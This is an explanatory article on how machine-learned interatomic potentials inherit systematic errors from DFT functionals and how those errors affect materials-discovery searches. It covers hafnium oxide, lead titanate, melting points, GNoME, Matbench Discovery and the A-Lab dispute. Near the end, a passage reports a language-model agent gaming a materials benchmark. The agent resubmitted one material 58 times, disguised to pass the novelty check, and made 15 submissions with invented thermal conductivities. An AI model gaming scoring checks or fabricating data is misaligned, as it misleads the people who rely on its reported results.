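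To test whether the fault lay in one network, the team repeated the search with public PBE-trained models, including NequIP-OAM-L, MatterSim and MACE-MP-0. The I41/amd crystal was the most stable structure every time. That makes an accident of training unlikely, but models trained on labels from the same functional can easily share a mistake. The team settled the question by calculating the energies of the competing crystals directly with PBE, without a network. I41/amd again had the lowest energy, so the wrong ground state came from the functional. The models also misplaced a few of the higher-energy phases relative to PBE, which is fit error.

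Tang and colleagues then recalculated the energies with four other functionals: PBE with a dispersion term, SCAN, PBEsol (a version of PBE adjusted for solids) and LDA (the local density approximation, an older functional that uses only the density at each point). None of them gave I41/amd the lowest energy. Its energy relative to the monoclinic crystal rose across the four functionals in the order listed, and with LDA it was the highest of all the phases they considered. The Pbcn phase behaved similarly, rising from 0.05 eV per formula unit above the monoclinic crystal with PBE to 0.18 eV with LDA.

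The I41/amd and Pbcn crystals have larger volumes than the other phases, and each of their hafnium atoms has only six oxygen neighbours. PBE gives the largest volumes of the functionals tested and LDA the smallest, so Tang and colleagues think PBE makes such open structures too stable. This fits with how PBE generally tends to bind atoms in solids too weakly, since a dense crystal, with more neighbours per atom, should lose more binding energy than an open one. However, the explanation is based on a correlation across a handful of phases. The team also looked for a common pattern in bond lengths and angles and found none.

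Tang and colleagues don't name the I41/amd crystal among the phases in their training data. If it was absent, the network learned PBE's bias from other arrangements of hafnium and oxygen and applied it to a new one. Fitted corrections like the Materials Project's probably wouldn't help, because they depend mainly on composition.

The same bias affects predictions of how the material behaves in a device. One form of hafnium oxide is ferroelectric: it has a built-in electric polarisation that a voltage can reverse. During the reversal, the atoms must pass through a higher-energy arrangement, and the height of this energy barrier helps determine how easily the material switches. Tang and colleagues calculated four switching pathways with both PBE and PBEsol. When they fixed the crystal's dimensions, the two functionals gave comparable barriers and the same intermediate phases.

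When the crystal could change shape, as a real one can, PBE and PBEsol gave different results. On one pathway, PBEsol still led through a tetragonal phase, while PBE led through a structure resembling Pbcn, because reaching that large-volume phase takes so little energy in PBE. On the other three, the two functionals differed in the energies along the path or the details of the intermediate structure. These were direct DFT calculations with PBEsol as the reference, so they show that the pathway depends on the functional but can't establish which pathway is right. A potential trained on PBE would be expected to follow the PBE pathway.

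### Lead titanate: errors in both directions

PBEsol is more accurate than PBE for hafnium oxide, but it has its own errors. Lead titanate (PbTiO3) is a ferroelectric crystal that is stretched along one axis at room temperature. At about 750 K, it becomes cubic and loses its polarisation.

PBE exaggerates the crystal's stretch along its long axis. Beynon and Gattinoni (2026), in *An Exchange-Correlation Functional for Fast and Accurate Modeling of Ferroelectric Perovskites*, report an axis length of 4.77 Å with PBE, against a measured 4.15 Å. MACE-MPA-0, a public model trained on PBE data, gives 4.90 Å. (They state the model's overestimate as 6%, but the lengths they list make it 18%.) In a heating simulation with this model, the crystal became cubic at 1,429 K, almost twice the measured temperature. A potential they trained on labels from their own functional gave 738 K.

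With PBEsol labels, the error goes the other way, and the predicted transition temperature is too low. In *Disentangling the Discrepancy Between Theoretical and Experimental Curie Temperatures in Ferroelectric PbTiO3*, Li, Ahart and Liu (2026) tested whether the potential or the functional caused this. They simulated a block of 320 atoms directly with DFT, which takes a great deal of computation, and then with a potential trained on the same functional. Both simulations gave a transition at about 500 K, so the potential had reproduced its simulator and most of the shortfall came from PBEsol.

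The potential was also fast enough to simulate larger blocks, and with 5,000 atoms the predicted transition temperature rose to about 650 K, closer to the measured value. Part of this improvement was accidental, because the potential describes only short-range interactions and the resulting error partly cancelled the functional's. When Li and colleagues added the long-range electrical forces that a real crystal has, the predicted temperature fell again.

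### How small energy errors become large temperature errors

At the melting point Tm, the solid and the liquid have the same Gibbs free energy, which combines energy, volume and entropy into the quantity that decides which phase is stable. Let ΔG(T) be the liquid's free energy per atom minus the solid's. A free energy falls with temperature at a rate equal to the entropy, so near the melting point

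ΔG(T) ≈ −ΔS × (T − Tm)

where ΔS is the entropy of melting. Now suppose the simulator's errors add an amount ε to ΔG. The predicted melting point is the temperature at which the altered difference is zero:

−ΔS × (T − Tm) + ε = 0, so T − Tm = ε / ΔS

The entropy of melting is often around one Boltzmann constant per atom, or 0.0862 meV per kelvin. At that value, an error of 10 meV per atom shifts the melting point by 10/0.0862, or about 116 K. *Complementary approaches to the ab initio calculation of melting properties*, by Alfè, Gillan and Price, derives this formula to correct simulations that use an approximate potential in place of DFT. The formula is the leading term of a series, so it only roughly estimates very large shifts.

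Transitions with a smaller entropy change are even more sensitive to energy errors. The alloy AuCu changes from an ordered arrangement of gold and copper atoms to a disordered one at about 683 K. The entropy change is about half a Boltzmann constant per atom in *Computing binary alloy phase diagrams with explicit configurational and vibrational entropy* (Menon, Poul and colleagues, 2026), so each meV per atom of error shifts the transition by about 23 K.

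Menon and colleagues trained separate potentials on LDA, PBE and r2SCAN labels and calculated melting points with each:

| Labels | Gold | Copper |
|---|---|---|
| LDA | 1,166 K | 1,467 K |
| PBE | 845 K | 1,288 K |
| r2SCAN | 886 K | 1,346 K |
| Experiment | 1,337 K | 1,357 K |

To find out how much of the error came from the fit, the researchers recalculated the energies of simulated configurations with DFT and used the differences to correct the free energies. This raised gold's predicted melting point from 845 to 861 K for PBE and from 1,166 to 1,183 K for LDA. So the fit error was under 20 K, while PBE's own error was more than 450 K. By the formula above, these errors correspond to roughly 1.5 and 40 meV per atom.

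No functional in the table is best for both metals. r2SCAN is only 11 K off for copper but about 450 K off for gold, where the much older LDA does best. Across a wider range of materials, however, Shinagawa and colleagues report that r2SCAN labels halve the average melting-point error, to about 130 K.

PBE tends to predict melting points that are too low. *Melting temperature prediction via first principles and deep learning* (2022) attributes this to PBE making bonds too weak. A solid has more bonds than its liquid, so PBE underestimates the solid's binding by more than the liquid's. This makes ε negative, and the solid melts at too low a temperature. For magnesium oxide, *First-principle study of the melting temperature of MgO* (2019) obtained 2,747 K with PBE and 3,032 K with SCAN, against measured values of 3,040 to 3,250 K.

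Reaction rates magnify energy errors even more. The rate at which atoms cross an energy barrier E is roughly proportional to exp(−E/kT), where k is the Boltzmann constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature kT is about 26 meV, so underestimating the barrier by 60 meV makes the predicted rate about ten times too high.

### When the errors cancel

Only the difference between two errors enters these formulas. If a functional overestimates the energy by 200 meV per atom in both the solid and the liquid, ε is zero and the melting point is right. A constant error in the energy doesn't affect forces either, because a force is the rate at which the energy changes as an atom moves. The same kind of cancellation reduces errors in the calculated energies of reactions between similar oxides.

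Errors cancel only if the two states are similar in whatever the functional gets wrong, and having the same atoms is not enough. The two hafnium oxide crystals have the same composition but different densities, and PBE's error depends on density. Silicon is a harder case because the solid is an open network in which each atom has four neighbours, while the liquid is a denser metal. *Melting Si* (2018) reports that functionals of PBE's type underestimate the melting point by 200 K, and that the predicted melting point correlates with the calculated energy difference between silicon's ordinary crystal structure and a denser one called beta-tin. A modeller can therefore use this energy difference, which takes much less computation than the melting point, to estimate roughly how badly the errors will fail to cancel.

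### Two incompatible sets of labels in one dataset

The Materials Project applies the Hubbard U correction to eight metals (vanadium, chromium, manganese, iron, cobalt, nickel, molybdenum and tungsten), but only if the simulated cell also contains oxygen or fluorine. Many of the largest datasets, including MPtrj, Alexandria and OMat24, follow this rule, so their labels are on two energy scales.

Warford, Thiemann and Csányi (2026), in *Better without U*, compared 25,094 structures calculated both with and without U and found that the energies with U were higher by an average of 2.5 eV per corrected metal atom. They illustrate the consequence with a slab of 72 chromium atoms and a distant O2 molecule. Neither gets a U when they are in separate cells, but every chromium atom gets one when they share a cell. The total energy therefore jumps, even though the molecule is too far away to affect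 the metal.

A machine-learned potential can't reproduce this rule, because it calculates each atom's energy from the neighbours within a limited distance. Two iron atoms can have identical surroundings within that distance, even if one is in a cell of pure iron and the other is in a cell with some oxygen at the far end. The model receives the same inputs for both atoms, but their labels belong to different energy scales, so least squares fits an average of the two. As oxygen comes within range of clean metal, the predicted energy has to rise from the lower scale to the higher one, which produces a repulsive force.

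Warford and colleagues placed oxygen atoms on slabs of 54 elements and compared the models' binding energies with PBE's. Every model trained on the raw mixed labels predicted that oxygen binds too weakly to all eight corrected metals. MACE-OMAT-0, trained on OMat24, predicted that oxygen would not stick to any of them, even though iron rusts, and that they would repel it from more than 4 Å away. In simulations with this model and with MACE-MPA-0, iron also drifted away from iron oxide and nickel from nickel oxide, although metals normally bond readily to their own oxides. Palladium and aluminium, which never get a U correction, showed no such problem.

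This error comes from combining PBE calculations with and without U, and wouldn't appear if either method were used throughout. A comparison of models confirms this. A model trained on MatPES, which leaves out U, agreed best with PBE on the affected metals. Training on MPtrj with a constant energy shift for each corrected metal atom, chosen to align the two energy scales, also reduced the error.

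The model trained on OMat24 had more severe repulsion than the one trained on MPtrj, even though OMat24 is over 60 times larger. Warford and colleagues trace this to cells with little oxygen. In such a cell, many corrected metal atoms have their nearest oxygen at the edge of the model's range, so the model learns that the energy rises sharply as soon as oxygen comes within range. Larger datasets tend to include more unusual compositions and defects, so they may contain more of these cells.

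### Softening

Another systematic error comes from the choice of structures. To build the Materials Project, researchers used DFT to move the atoms of each crystal to the nearest energy minimum, and MPtrj consists of the steps along the way. Most of these steps are close to a minimum, where the forces are small. Surfaces, defects and atoms halfway through a jump have higher energies and are rare in the data.

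*Overcoming systematic softening in universal machine learning interatomic potentials by fine-tuning* (Deng, Choi and colleagues, 2024) tested three early general-purpose potentials, M3GNet, CHGNet and MACE-MP-0, on structures of this kind. All three predicted energies and forces that were too small. The paper calls this effect softening because, if you picture the energy as a landscape, the predicted hills were too low and the valleys too shallow.

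Researchers tested three models for systematic error in the forces they predict. They simulated 1,000 compounds at 1,000 K to move the atoms away from their resting positions, calculated the forces with both DFT and each model, and fitted a straight line to the model's forces against DFT's. A slope of 1 means no systematic error, but the slope was below 1 for more than 90% of the compounds in all three models. Predicted vibrations were also too slow for over 90% of a separate set of 229 compounds. For magnesium ions moving through crystals, the most accurate model, MACE-MP-0, had an average error of 0.30 eV in the energy barriers relative to DFT, and most of its barriers were too low. At room temperature, an error this large changes the predicted rate at which ions jump by a factor of about 100,000.

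Softening is part of the fit error (prediction − simulator), although it's easy to mistake for an inherited error because it is systematic. Deng and colleagues compared each potential with DFT on the same structures and found that DFT gave larger forces. The convergence argument doesn't rule out softening, because the argument assumes enough data of the relevant kind, and these datasets had very few high-energy structures.

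Softening can therefore be corrected with more calculations from the same simulator. Deng and colleagues multiplied all of CHGNet's energies by a single number, which they fitted to one DFT calculation of a high-energy structure of Li2B3PO8. The slope for that compound rose from 0.859 to 0.965, and the average force error fell from 0.190 to 0.166 eV/Å. Retraining the whole network on ten structures reduced the error to 0.125 eV/Å. One extra PBE calculation could not have corrected the ground state of hafnium oxide in this way, because it would have contained the same error.

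The training data has a similar gap at high pressure. In *Pressure-transferable universal machine-learning potentials*, De Breuck, da Silva and colleagues (2026) tested five published potentials trained or retrained on MatPES. At 25 GPa (about 250,000 atmospheres), their average errors against DFT were within 12 meV per atom of each other. At 150 GPa, the errors ranged from about 400 to 5,000 meV per atom. Two of the models underestimated the crystals' resistance to compression so much that their predicted volumes were off by 25 and 31%. A new potential whose training data included compressed crystals had an error of 21 meV per atom at the same pressure.

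Poor coverage can't explain every systematic fit error, however. *Energy Underprediction from Symmetry in Machine-Learning Interatomic Potentials* (Nong, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested nine potentials on more than 150,000 Materials Project crystals, over 90% of which were in the training data. Most of the leading models still underpredicted the energy above the hull relative to DFT, and even the best had an average error of about 30 meV per atom. The errors were largest in highly symmetric crystals, and the paper attributes them to how the models handle symmetry.

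## How does inherited error affect searches for new materials?

A search is more exposed to a model's errors than a single prediction is, because it keeps the compounds with the lowest predicted energies. A prediction can be low because the compound is stable or because the model underestimates its energy, so compounds with underestimated energies are overrepresented among those the search keeps.

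### How selection favours flattering errors

Suppose the true energies above the hull of a large set of candidates follow a bell curve with a mean of 100 meV per atom and a standard deviation of 80. Suppose also that the prediction errors average zero, have a standard deviation of 60 and are unrelated to the true energies. The predictions then follow a bell curve with the same mean and a standard deviation of √(80² + 60²) = 100. The searcher keeps every candidate predicted at or below zero, which is about 16% of them.

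The predictions for these survivors average −52.5 meV per atom. Their true energies are higher, because only 80²/100², or 64%, of the variance in the predictions comes from real differences between compounds. For a prediction p, the expected true energy is

100 + 0.64 × (p − 100)

which gives about +2 when p is −52.5. The list looks comfortably stable, but the average compound on it is slightly above the hull. The errors of the survivors average about −55, although the model has no bias over the whole set. About 47% of the survivors are truly stable. That still makes the search worthwhile, since only 11% of the original candidates are.

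The effect is stronger when good candidates are rarer. If the candidates' true energies averaged 200 instead of 100, the survivors would have an average predicted energy of −37 and an average true energy of +48.

Suppose the predictions for one chemical family are all a further 50 meV per atom too low. An inherited error can cause this. For example, if DFT overestimates the energy of a competing compound such as AX, all the compounds that would decompose into AX look more stable than they are. The share of the family that passes rises from 16% to about 31%, and the true energies of those that pass average +27 meV per atom. If the family made up a tenth of the candidates, it would make up about 18% of the final list.

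Researchers usually use DFT to recalculate the compounds that pass the screen before publishing them. This catches compounds that passed because of fit error, but not the family's extra −50, because the new calculation contains the same error.

### GNoME's own check

*Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023) describes GNoME, a very large search of this kind by Google DeepMind. The team generated more than a billion candidate structures by modifying known crystals, and used neural networks to predict which would be stable. They ran DFT on the most promising ones, added the results to the training data and repeated this for six rounds. By the end, DFT confirmed as stable more than 80% of the structures the networks selected, compared with less than 6% at the start. The search added 381,000 entries to the convex hull.

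The networks' final error was 11 meV per atom. Both this figure and the 80% measure the networks against PBE calculations, so neither includes PBE's own error.

To test how much their results depended on PBE, the team recalculated some of the materials with r2SCAN. They calculated the decomposition energy, which compares a compound's energy with that of the lowest-energy combination of competing materials and is negative for a stable compound. It stayed negative for 84% of the compounds of two or three elements, and 86.8% of the four-element compounds they tested remained stable. The comparable figure for the Materials Project was 90%.

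Merchant and colleagues also found that 736 of their structures matched crystals that experimenters had made independently. This confirms some of the predictions but doesn't give a success rate, because nobody has tried to make most of the other structures.

### Where PBE and r2SCAN disagree

An average of about 85% could hide large differences between kinds of material. Aduru (2026), in *Chemistry-resolved disagreement between Materials Project-compatible PBE(+U) and r²SCAN stability verdicts*, looked for such differences in the 139,541 GNoME materials with published r²SCAN results. The paper is a single-author preprint by the founder of a materials-informatics company, who has published the analysis code and decision rules.

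Aduru counts a flip when a material that GNoME listed as stable has a positive decomposition energy with r2SCAN, measured against the compounds in the Materials Project. Overall, 13.0% of the materials flipped. Among four-element compounds, the rate ranged from 4.0% for intermetallics without lanthanides or 3d metals (the elements from scandium to zinc) to 30.7% for oxides that contain a 3d metal but no lanthanide.

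Many GNoME materials differ from one another only by a swapped element or two, so they don't count as independent evidence. Aduru therefore sorted them into 8,429 structural groups and resampled whole groups to estimate the uncertainty. The 95% intervals were 3.3–4.7% and 27.7–33.8%. The gap between them is probably somewhat exaggerated, because they come from the two most extreme of 23 categories, which were picked out after the analysis.

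The rates also depend on which competing materials the hull includes. Against the largest reference set in the GNoME release, the overall flip rate was 25.8%, and the two extremes rose to 14.5% and 37.4%. The release doesn't document how that hull was built, and the hull may mix energies from different functionals.

Compounds near the hull flip most often, but chemistry makes a difference at every distance. The table gives the flip rates for four-element compounds, this time including those with lanthanides, as Aduru reports them:

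| Distance below the PBE hull (meV per atom) | Oxides with a 3d metal | Intermetallics without a 3d metal |
|---|---|---|
| 50 to 100 | 11.1% | 0.5% |
| 20 to 50 | 23.1% | 1.2% |
| 10 to 20 | 29.4% | 4.3% |
| 0 to 10 | 40.1% | 15.9% |

The effect of changing the functional partly resembles the family bias in the worked example. In the two extreme categories, r2SCAN raised the decomposition energies of the oxides by an average of 14.7 meV per atom and lowered those of the intermetallics by an average of 8.9. The changes varied widely within each category, with standard deviations of 55.7 meV per atom for the oxides and 23.8 for the intermetallics, so the averages poorly predict the change for any one compound.

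### The link with Hubbard U elements

Among the chemical features, the best predictor of a flip was whether the compound contained one of the eight metals to which the Materials Project applies a Hubbard U. Compounds with one of these metals had 3.45 times the odds of a flip, after adjusting for the other features in the model. This corresponds to an average difference in probability of about 15 percentage points.

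The selective use of U can't explain all the flips, because they are also common in compounds without oxygen or fluorine, which never get a U. Among four-element compounds without oxygen or fluorine, 21.9% of those with one of the eight metals flipped, against 7.4% of those with no 3d metal, molybdenum or tungsten. Iron shows nearly the reverse of the pattern we would expect if U caused the flips, since it made a larger difference where it gets no U. In borides, carbides and silicides, where iron gets no U, 54.0% of the compounds with iron flipped, against 13.0% of those without it. In oxides, where iron does get a U, the rates were 24.1% and 19.1%.

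Aduru proposes magnetism as a possible cause but does not test it. r2SCAN overestimates the magnetisation of iron, so it may give wrong energies for magnetic metals and their compounds. If so, the r2SCAN results, rather than the PBE results, are wrong for many of the iron compounds that flip.

The study therefore measures how much two methods of calculation disagree, but doesn't establish which of them is right. Kothakonda and colleagues found that r2SCAN's advantage over PBE is smaller for decomposition energies than for formation energies, which is another reason not to treat the r2SCAN results as the truth. Even a low flip rate wouldn't guarantee that either functional is right, because the two can share an error. Some of the disagreement may also come from other differences between the calculations. The PBE energies include U and fitted corrections, while the release documents no corrections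 to the r2SCAN energies, and the team let the atoms settle into new positions for the r2SCAN calculations.

These data also offer a rough test of the selection effect. If GNoME's search favoured compounds whose stability PBE overestimates, its materials should flip more often than compounds that entered databases in other ways. Overall, 13.0% of them flipped, compared with 14.9% of stable Materials Project compounds. For four-element oxides with a 3d metal and no lanthanide, the rates were 30.7% for GNoME and 13.3% for the Materials Project, as the selection effect would predict. For three-element intermetallics with neither a lanthanide nor a 3d metal, the difference ran the other way, with rates of 7.9% for GNoME and 15.7% for the Materials Project.

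When Aduru compared similar compounds across 20 chemical categories, GNoME's rate was only one or two percentage points higher. This is weak evidence in either direction because the comparison didn't match compounds by their distance from the hull, and some of the Materials Project compounds are themselves theoretical predictions.

The flip rates also provide almost no evidence about five-element compounds, which make up nearly a third of the database. The GNoME team recalculated only 229 of these 177,392 compounds with r2SCAN, compared with about 31% of the three- and four-element ones.

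### Choosing what to recalculate

If the owner of a database can recalculate only 20% of its entries with r2SCAN, choosing them at random would find 20% of the flips, on average. Aduru compared random selection with three ways of ranking the entries, using 117,018 materials with known PBE decomposition energies.

For each comparison, half of the structural groups served to estimate how often each kind of compound flips, and the other half served as the test. Keeping whole groups together prevented near-copies of a test compound from informing the estimates. Aduru repeated the split 20 times and averaged the results:

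| Ranking method | Share of flips found with a 20% budget |
|---|---|
| Random | 20.0% |
| Chemical composition | 37.6% |
| Distance from the PBE hull | 40.4% |
| Both together | 45.8% |

Distance from the hull is already in the database, so using it requires no new calculations, and it found more of the flips than composition did at every budget tested. Combining the two found another 5.4% of the flips and beat distance alone in all 20 splits. With a budget of 50%, the combined method found 84.0% of the flips, compared with 77.0% for distance alone.

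The budget counts entries, not computing time, and large crystals take much longer to calculate than small ones. The percentages refer to disagreements found, not errors corrected. Even so, the method gives a sensible order for rechecking a long list of predictions, starting near the hull and giving priority to compounds of iron, cobalt, chromium and manganese.

### False positives near the hull

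Fit error also adds false positives. *A framework to evaluate machine learning crystal stability predictions* (Riebesell, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Matbench Discovery leaderboard to measure them. The models are trained on the Materials Project and then predict the stability of about 215,000 other crystals, of which about 33,000 are on or below the hull according to DFT.

The main finding is that a model with a small average error can still choose badly, because so many candidates lie close to the hull. These were the results for four of the models in the 2025 paper:

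| Model | Average error (meV per atom) | Share of compounds predicted stable that DFT confirms |
|---|---|---|
| eSEN-30M-MP | 33 | 80% |
| MACE-MP-0 | 57 | 58% |
| CHGNet | 63 | 51% |
| M3GNet | 75 | 44% |

Even the best model was wrong about one in five of the compounds it predicted to be stable. Reducing the average error doesn't always make such predictions more reliable. A variant of an older model, CGCNN, reduced the average error from 138 to 113 meV per atom, but the share of its stable predictions that DFT confirmed fell from 44% to 39%. Riebesell and colleagues explain that more of the variant's predictions were clustered around zero, where small errors change whether a compound is classed as stable.

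The benchmark serves its purpose of finding models that can reduce the number of DFT calculations needed. But like any test against DFT labels, it can't detect inherited error. If PBE wrongly puts a compound on the hull, a model that correctly rejects the compound is scored as wrong.

### Generative models scored by machine-learned potentials

A generative model proposes new crystal structures instead of screening a list. Running DFT on every proposal would take too long, so researchers often check them with machine-learned potentials. In that case, one model trained on DFT data evaluates the output of another.

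Betala, Gleason and colleagues (2025) tested 12 generative models in this way in *LEMAT-GENBENCH*, using 2,500 structures from nearly every model. They estimated each structure's energy above the hull by averaging the predictions of three potentials, MACE-MP, UMA and Orb-v3. They then counted the structures that were stable, different from the model's other proposals and absent from a reference collection of about 5 million crystals. These made up no more than 1% of any model's structures. The best model, PLaID++, produced 22, and MatterGen, a well-known model from Microsoft, produced 2.

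These scores are harsh largely because of the scoring method. The team scored the structures as the models generated them, without first relaxing them (moving the atoms to a lower-energy arrangement). When the team relaxed the structures with UMA, the share of stable proposals from one model, ADiT, rose from 0.1% to 17.6%. The stability threshold was also so strict that only 2.2% of a sample of experimentally known compounds passed. With a looser limit of 100 meV per atom above the hull, 63.2% of the known compounds passed, and 15.8% of MatterGen's proposals were both new and within the limit.

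The choice of competing materials matters as much for PLaID++ as it did for GNoME. About 27.2% of PLaID++'s structures appeared stable when compared with a much smaller reference set, but 6.4% did when compared with the full collection.

Comparing a potential's energies with a hull calculated with DFT causes a subtler problem, because each potential has biases that the DFT hull doesn't share. Betala and colleagues instead used the same potential to calculate energies for both the candidate and its competitors, so that shared biases would cancel. They tested this on crystals with known DFT results, using a score that accounts for both false positives and missed compounds and equals 1 for perfect agreement. With a threshold of 10 meV per atom, the score rose from 0.67 to 0.83 for UMA and from 0.66 to 0.81 for Orb-v3.

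Averaging three potentials improves agreement with DFT but not with experiment, because it reduces errors that differ between the potentials and keeps any errors they all learned from DFT. Betala and colleagues warn that the average can also deviate systematically from DFT, especially near the stability threshold.

### The A-Lab dispute

The most direct way to test a predicted compound is to make it. A-Lab, an automated laboratory in Berkeley, uses robots to mix and heat powders and measure how the products scatter X-rays. Software then checks the measurements for the target compound and adjusts the recipe if it isn't found. A-Lab's targets came from the Materials Project's list of compounds that had been calculated but not made.

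*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) reported that A-Lab had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. The result appeared to show that DFT predictions reliably lead to new materials.

Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, examined the products and concluded that none was new. Their main objection was that the predicted compounds were all ordered, while two thirds of the claimed successes were probably disordered versions that chemists already knew. In an ordered crystal, each element has its own set of positions, while in a disordered one, two or more elements share the same positions at random.

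X-ray patterns can often distinguish an ordered structure from a disordered one, because ordering tends to produce extra peaks. But if the elements have similar numbers of electrons, they scatter X-rays almost equally, and the extra peaks may be too weak to see. Leeman and colleagues also found that mixtures of known compounds fitted some patterns better than the target compound did, and judged that automated analysis of such patterns was not yet reliable.

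The A-Lab team later corrected the paper and removed the word "novel" from its title. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues explain in *Author Correction* that they had used the word to mean new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. They reanalysed the X-ray patterns by hand and confirmed 36 of the 40 reported successes, while the other 4 were inconclusive. They also dropped one compound that had been in the training data by mistake. Referees reviewed the new analysis.

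In the correction, the A-Lab team largely concedes the critics' point about novelty. The two sides still disagree widely about what the robots made, with the team standing by 36 identifications, whereas Leeman and colleagues thought most of the products were misidentified. Whichever side is right, the count of successes can't be used to measure how often DFT correctly predicts new compounds.

### What ordered-crystal calculations leave out

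Disorder is a different problem from inherited energy error. DFT could give exactly the right energy for an ordered crystal and the laboratory could still produce a disordered one, because the usual calculation is for absolute zero and furnaces are hot. Disorder adds entropy, which lowers the free energy at high temperatures. If two elements share a set of positions equally and at random, the reduction is

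kT × ln 2

for each shared position, or about 60 meV at 1,000 K.

*Materials research with a general-purpose agent* (Pires, Cavignac and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which this matters. In its DFT data, forming the ordered compound SrSnS2 from SrS and SnS releases only 6 meV per atom. Strontium and tin occupy half of the atomic positions, so mixing them at random could lower the free energy by up to 30 meV per atom at 1,000 K. Mixing usually raises the energy too, but the ordered compound is only 6 meV per atom more stable than SrS and SnS, so the likely product is a disordered alloy.

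MatterGen proposed TaCr2O6 as an ordered crystal. The compound made in the laboratory was disordered, according to *Generative design of inorganic materials* (Recatala-Gomez, Dai and colleagues, 2026), although its measured stiffness was within 20% of the prediction. *Continued Challenges in High-Throughput Materials Predictions* (Juelsholt, 2025) uses the same case to illustrate how prediction tools can mistake known disordered materials for new ordered ones. *From Database to Diffractometer*, a 2026 conference talk, reports that attempts to make predicted superconductors consistently produced disordered phases instead of the target structures.

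Even with a better functional, fixing this would require calculating the disordered alternatives, which takes many more structures or a model of the mixing. Leeman and colleagues note that the Materials Project contains no compositionally disordered compounds, so a model trained on it has no examples of them to learn from.

Stability calculations also leave out kinetics, or how fast atoms can rearrange. A stable compound may never form because some other product forms first, and an unstable one may last indefinitely. Graphite is more stable than diamond at ordinary pressure, but diamond doesn't turn into graphite on any human timescale. A compound slightly above the hull can therefore be worth trying to make, even if the calculation is exactly right.

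The energy a reaction releases is also a poor guide to a good recipe. Pires and colleagues calculated reactions between pairs of 193,416 compounds that their database lists as stable. They then ranked possible routes to a target by the energy released and compared the ranking with published recipes. The ranking did worse than chance at picking the ingredients chemists had used. The most energetic reactions tend to involve reactive metals, carbides or peroxides, which nobody handles in air. Many ordinary recipes also release a gas, and the calculations assume absolute zero, so they leave out the entropy that drives such reactions in a furnace.

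### Language-model agents

Pires and colleagues gave these data to Claude Opus 5.5, working as an agent that could run searches and programs and decide what to do next, and asked it for a new solar-cell material made of common, non-toxic elements. The agent first picked SrSnS2, then rejected it because of the 6 meV margin and the risk of disorder. It moved on to Sr2ZnP2, a compound that chemists had made once, in 2011, with half of the zinc positions empty.

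This was a single run, and no laboratory tested the new proposal. But it shows that an agent can use information about the limits of its data to discard a candidate that a simple stability filter would keep. The team had written descriptions of each tool, including its typical errors and when its results fail.

Discovered Materials' *Material Discovery Bench*, from 2026, tested seven language models on a harder search. The models had to find new electrical insulators that conduct heat well, for use in stacked computer chips. To pass, a material needed a thermal conductivity above 20 W/(m·K), a dielectric constant below 10 and enough stiffness. It also had to be dynamically stable, meaning that small displacements of its atoms don't make the structure collapse. Dynamical stability is a weaker condition than being on the hull, since a compound can resist small disturbances and still have much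 more energy than its competitors.

All seven models found materials that passed, more than 500 in total. GPT-5.6 Sol did best, averaging 4.0 per run. The models also had to propose a recipe for depositing each material as a thin film. A language model graded the recipes using criteria written by specialists, who also reviewed and calibrated its grading. Only one recipe, from GPT-5.6 Sol, was plausible enough that a reviewer would attempt it. The grader found critical flaws in 81% of GPT-5.6 Sol's recipes, 88% of Claude Fable 5's and 96% of Claude Opus 5's.

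Some of the agents also exploited the scoring system. In one earlier run, Claude Fable 5 submitted the same material 58 times by describing it with larger and larger repeating units, which the novelty check didn't recognise as identical. In another, it made 15 submissions in a row with invented thermal conductivities. These are faults in the agent's conduct, not in DFT, but a search that keeps the best-scoring candidates can also exploit errors in the simulator, even if nobody intends it to.

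An expert might still find a better route to a material whose recipe is bad. Thin films are also a demanding test, because the recipe must specify a deposition method, ingredients and conditions that all work together. Discovered Materials is now trying to make the one material with a plausible recipe.

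## Why do the model's own error bars miss the problem?

Many machine-learned potentials can attach an error bar to each prediction, so a searcher could discard any candidate whose bar crosses the hull. This helps against fit error but does little against inherited error, because the common methods calculate the bar's width from the model and its training labels, and those labels come from the simulator. *Surrogate-Based Bayesian Inference* (Roberts, Dietze and Huggins, 2026) reviews fast statistical copies of simulators across the sciences. It describes the uncertainty attached to such a copy as uncertainty about the simulator's output, which arises because modellers can run the simulator only a limited number of times.

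### What each method estimates

An ensemble is a set of models trained for the same task from different random starting points, on different subsets of the data or with different designs. Where the models disagree, some must be wrong, so modellers use the spread as an error bar. *Benchmarking Chemically Scalable Machine-Learning Interatomic Potentials for Large-Scale Simulations of Multicomponent Alloys* (2026) uses eight models of each of two designs and measures the spread as the largest deviation of any model from the average. It then compares the spread with the difference between the average and the DFT value, which it treats as the true error.

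A little algebra shows why the spread can't include inherited error. Let b be the inherited error for some structure and e_k the fit error of model k. Then

prediction of model k = truth + b + e_k

average prediction = truth + b + (average of the e's)

and the difference between the two is e_k minus the average of the e's. The inherited error b has dropped out. So has any fit error that all the models share, such as softening, which means that an ensemble can underestimate even the distance from DFT.

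Bayesian methods start with a wide range of possible parameter values and narrow it as data come in. The remaining range, called the posterior, gives a range of predictions that is wider when the labels are fewer or noisier, but DFT labels have almost no random noise. Kermode (2026), in *Jackknife-conformal uncertainty for linear ACE potentials*, explains that a potential's error comes mainly from its formula being unable to fit every label exactly. With more data, the posterior shrinks towards the best-fitting parameters, but this error remains. The range of predictions therefore reflects how precisely the labels determine the best fit, and it can be much narrower than the gap between the potential's predictions and the simulator's.

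A jackknife refits the model many times, leaving out one training example each time, and records how far each prediction moves. A prediction that moves a lot depends heavily on a few examples and is probably unreliable. But every refit uses labels from the same functional, so all the refits inherit its error.

Conformal prediction calculates error bars from the model's observed errors. The modeller sets aside some labelled examples for calibration and scores each by dividing the size of the model's error by a rough estimate of its uncertainty. With 99 examples and a target of 90%, the modeller takes the 90th smallest score and multiplies each new prediction's rough uncertainty by it to get the margin on either side of the prediction. If the new case is exchangeable with the calibration cases, meaning that any ordering of the 100 cases is equally likely, its score is equally likely to have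 any rank from 1 to 100. It therefore has a 90% chance of being no larger than the 90th smallest calibration score. This guarantee assumes nothing about the shape of the errors, and it holds even for a poor model, although the intervals will be wide.

The guarantee covers whatever quantity was used to compute the scores. *Flexible Uncertainty Calibration for Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials* (Ho, Ortner and Wang, 2025) applies a related method to the forces from MACE-MP-0, using the DFT force as the "ground-truth" value. An interval calibrated this way should contain the force that DFT would give.

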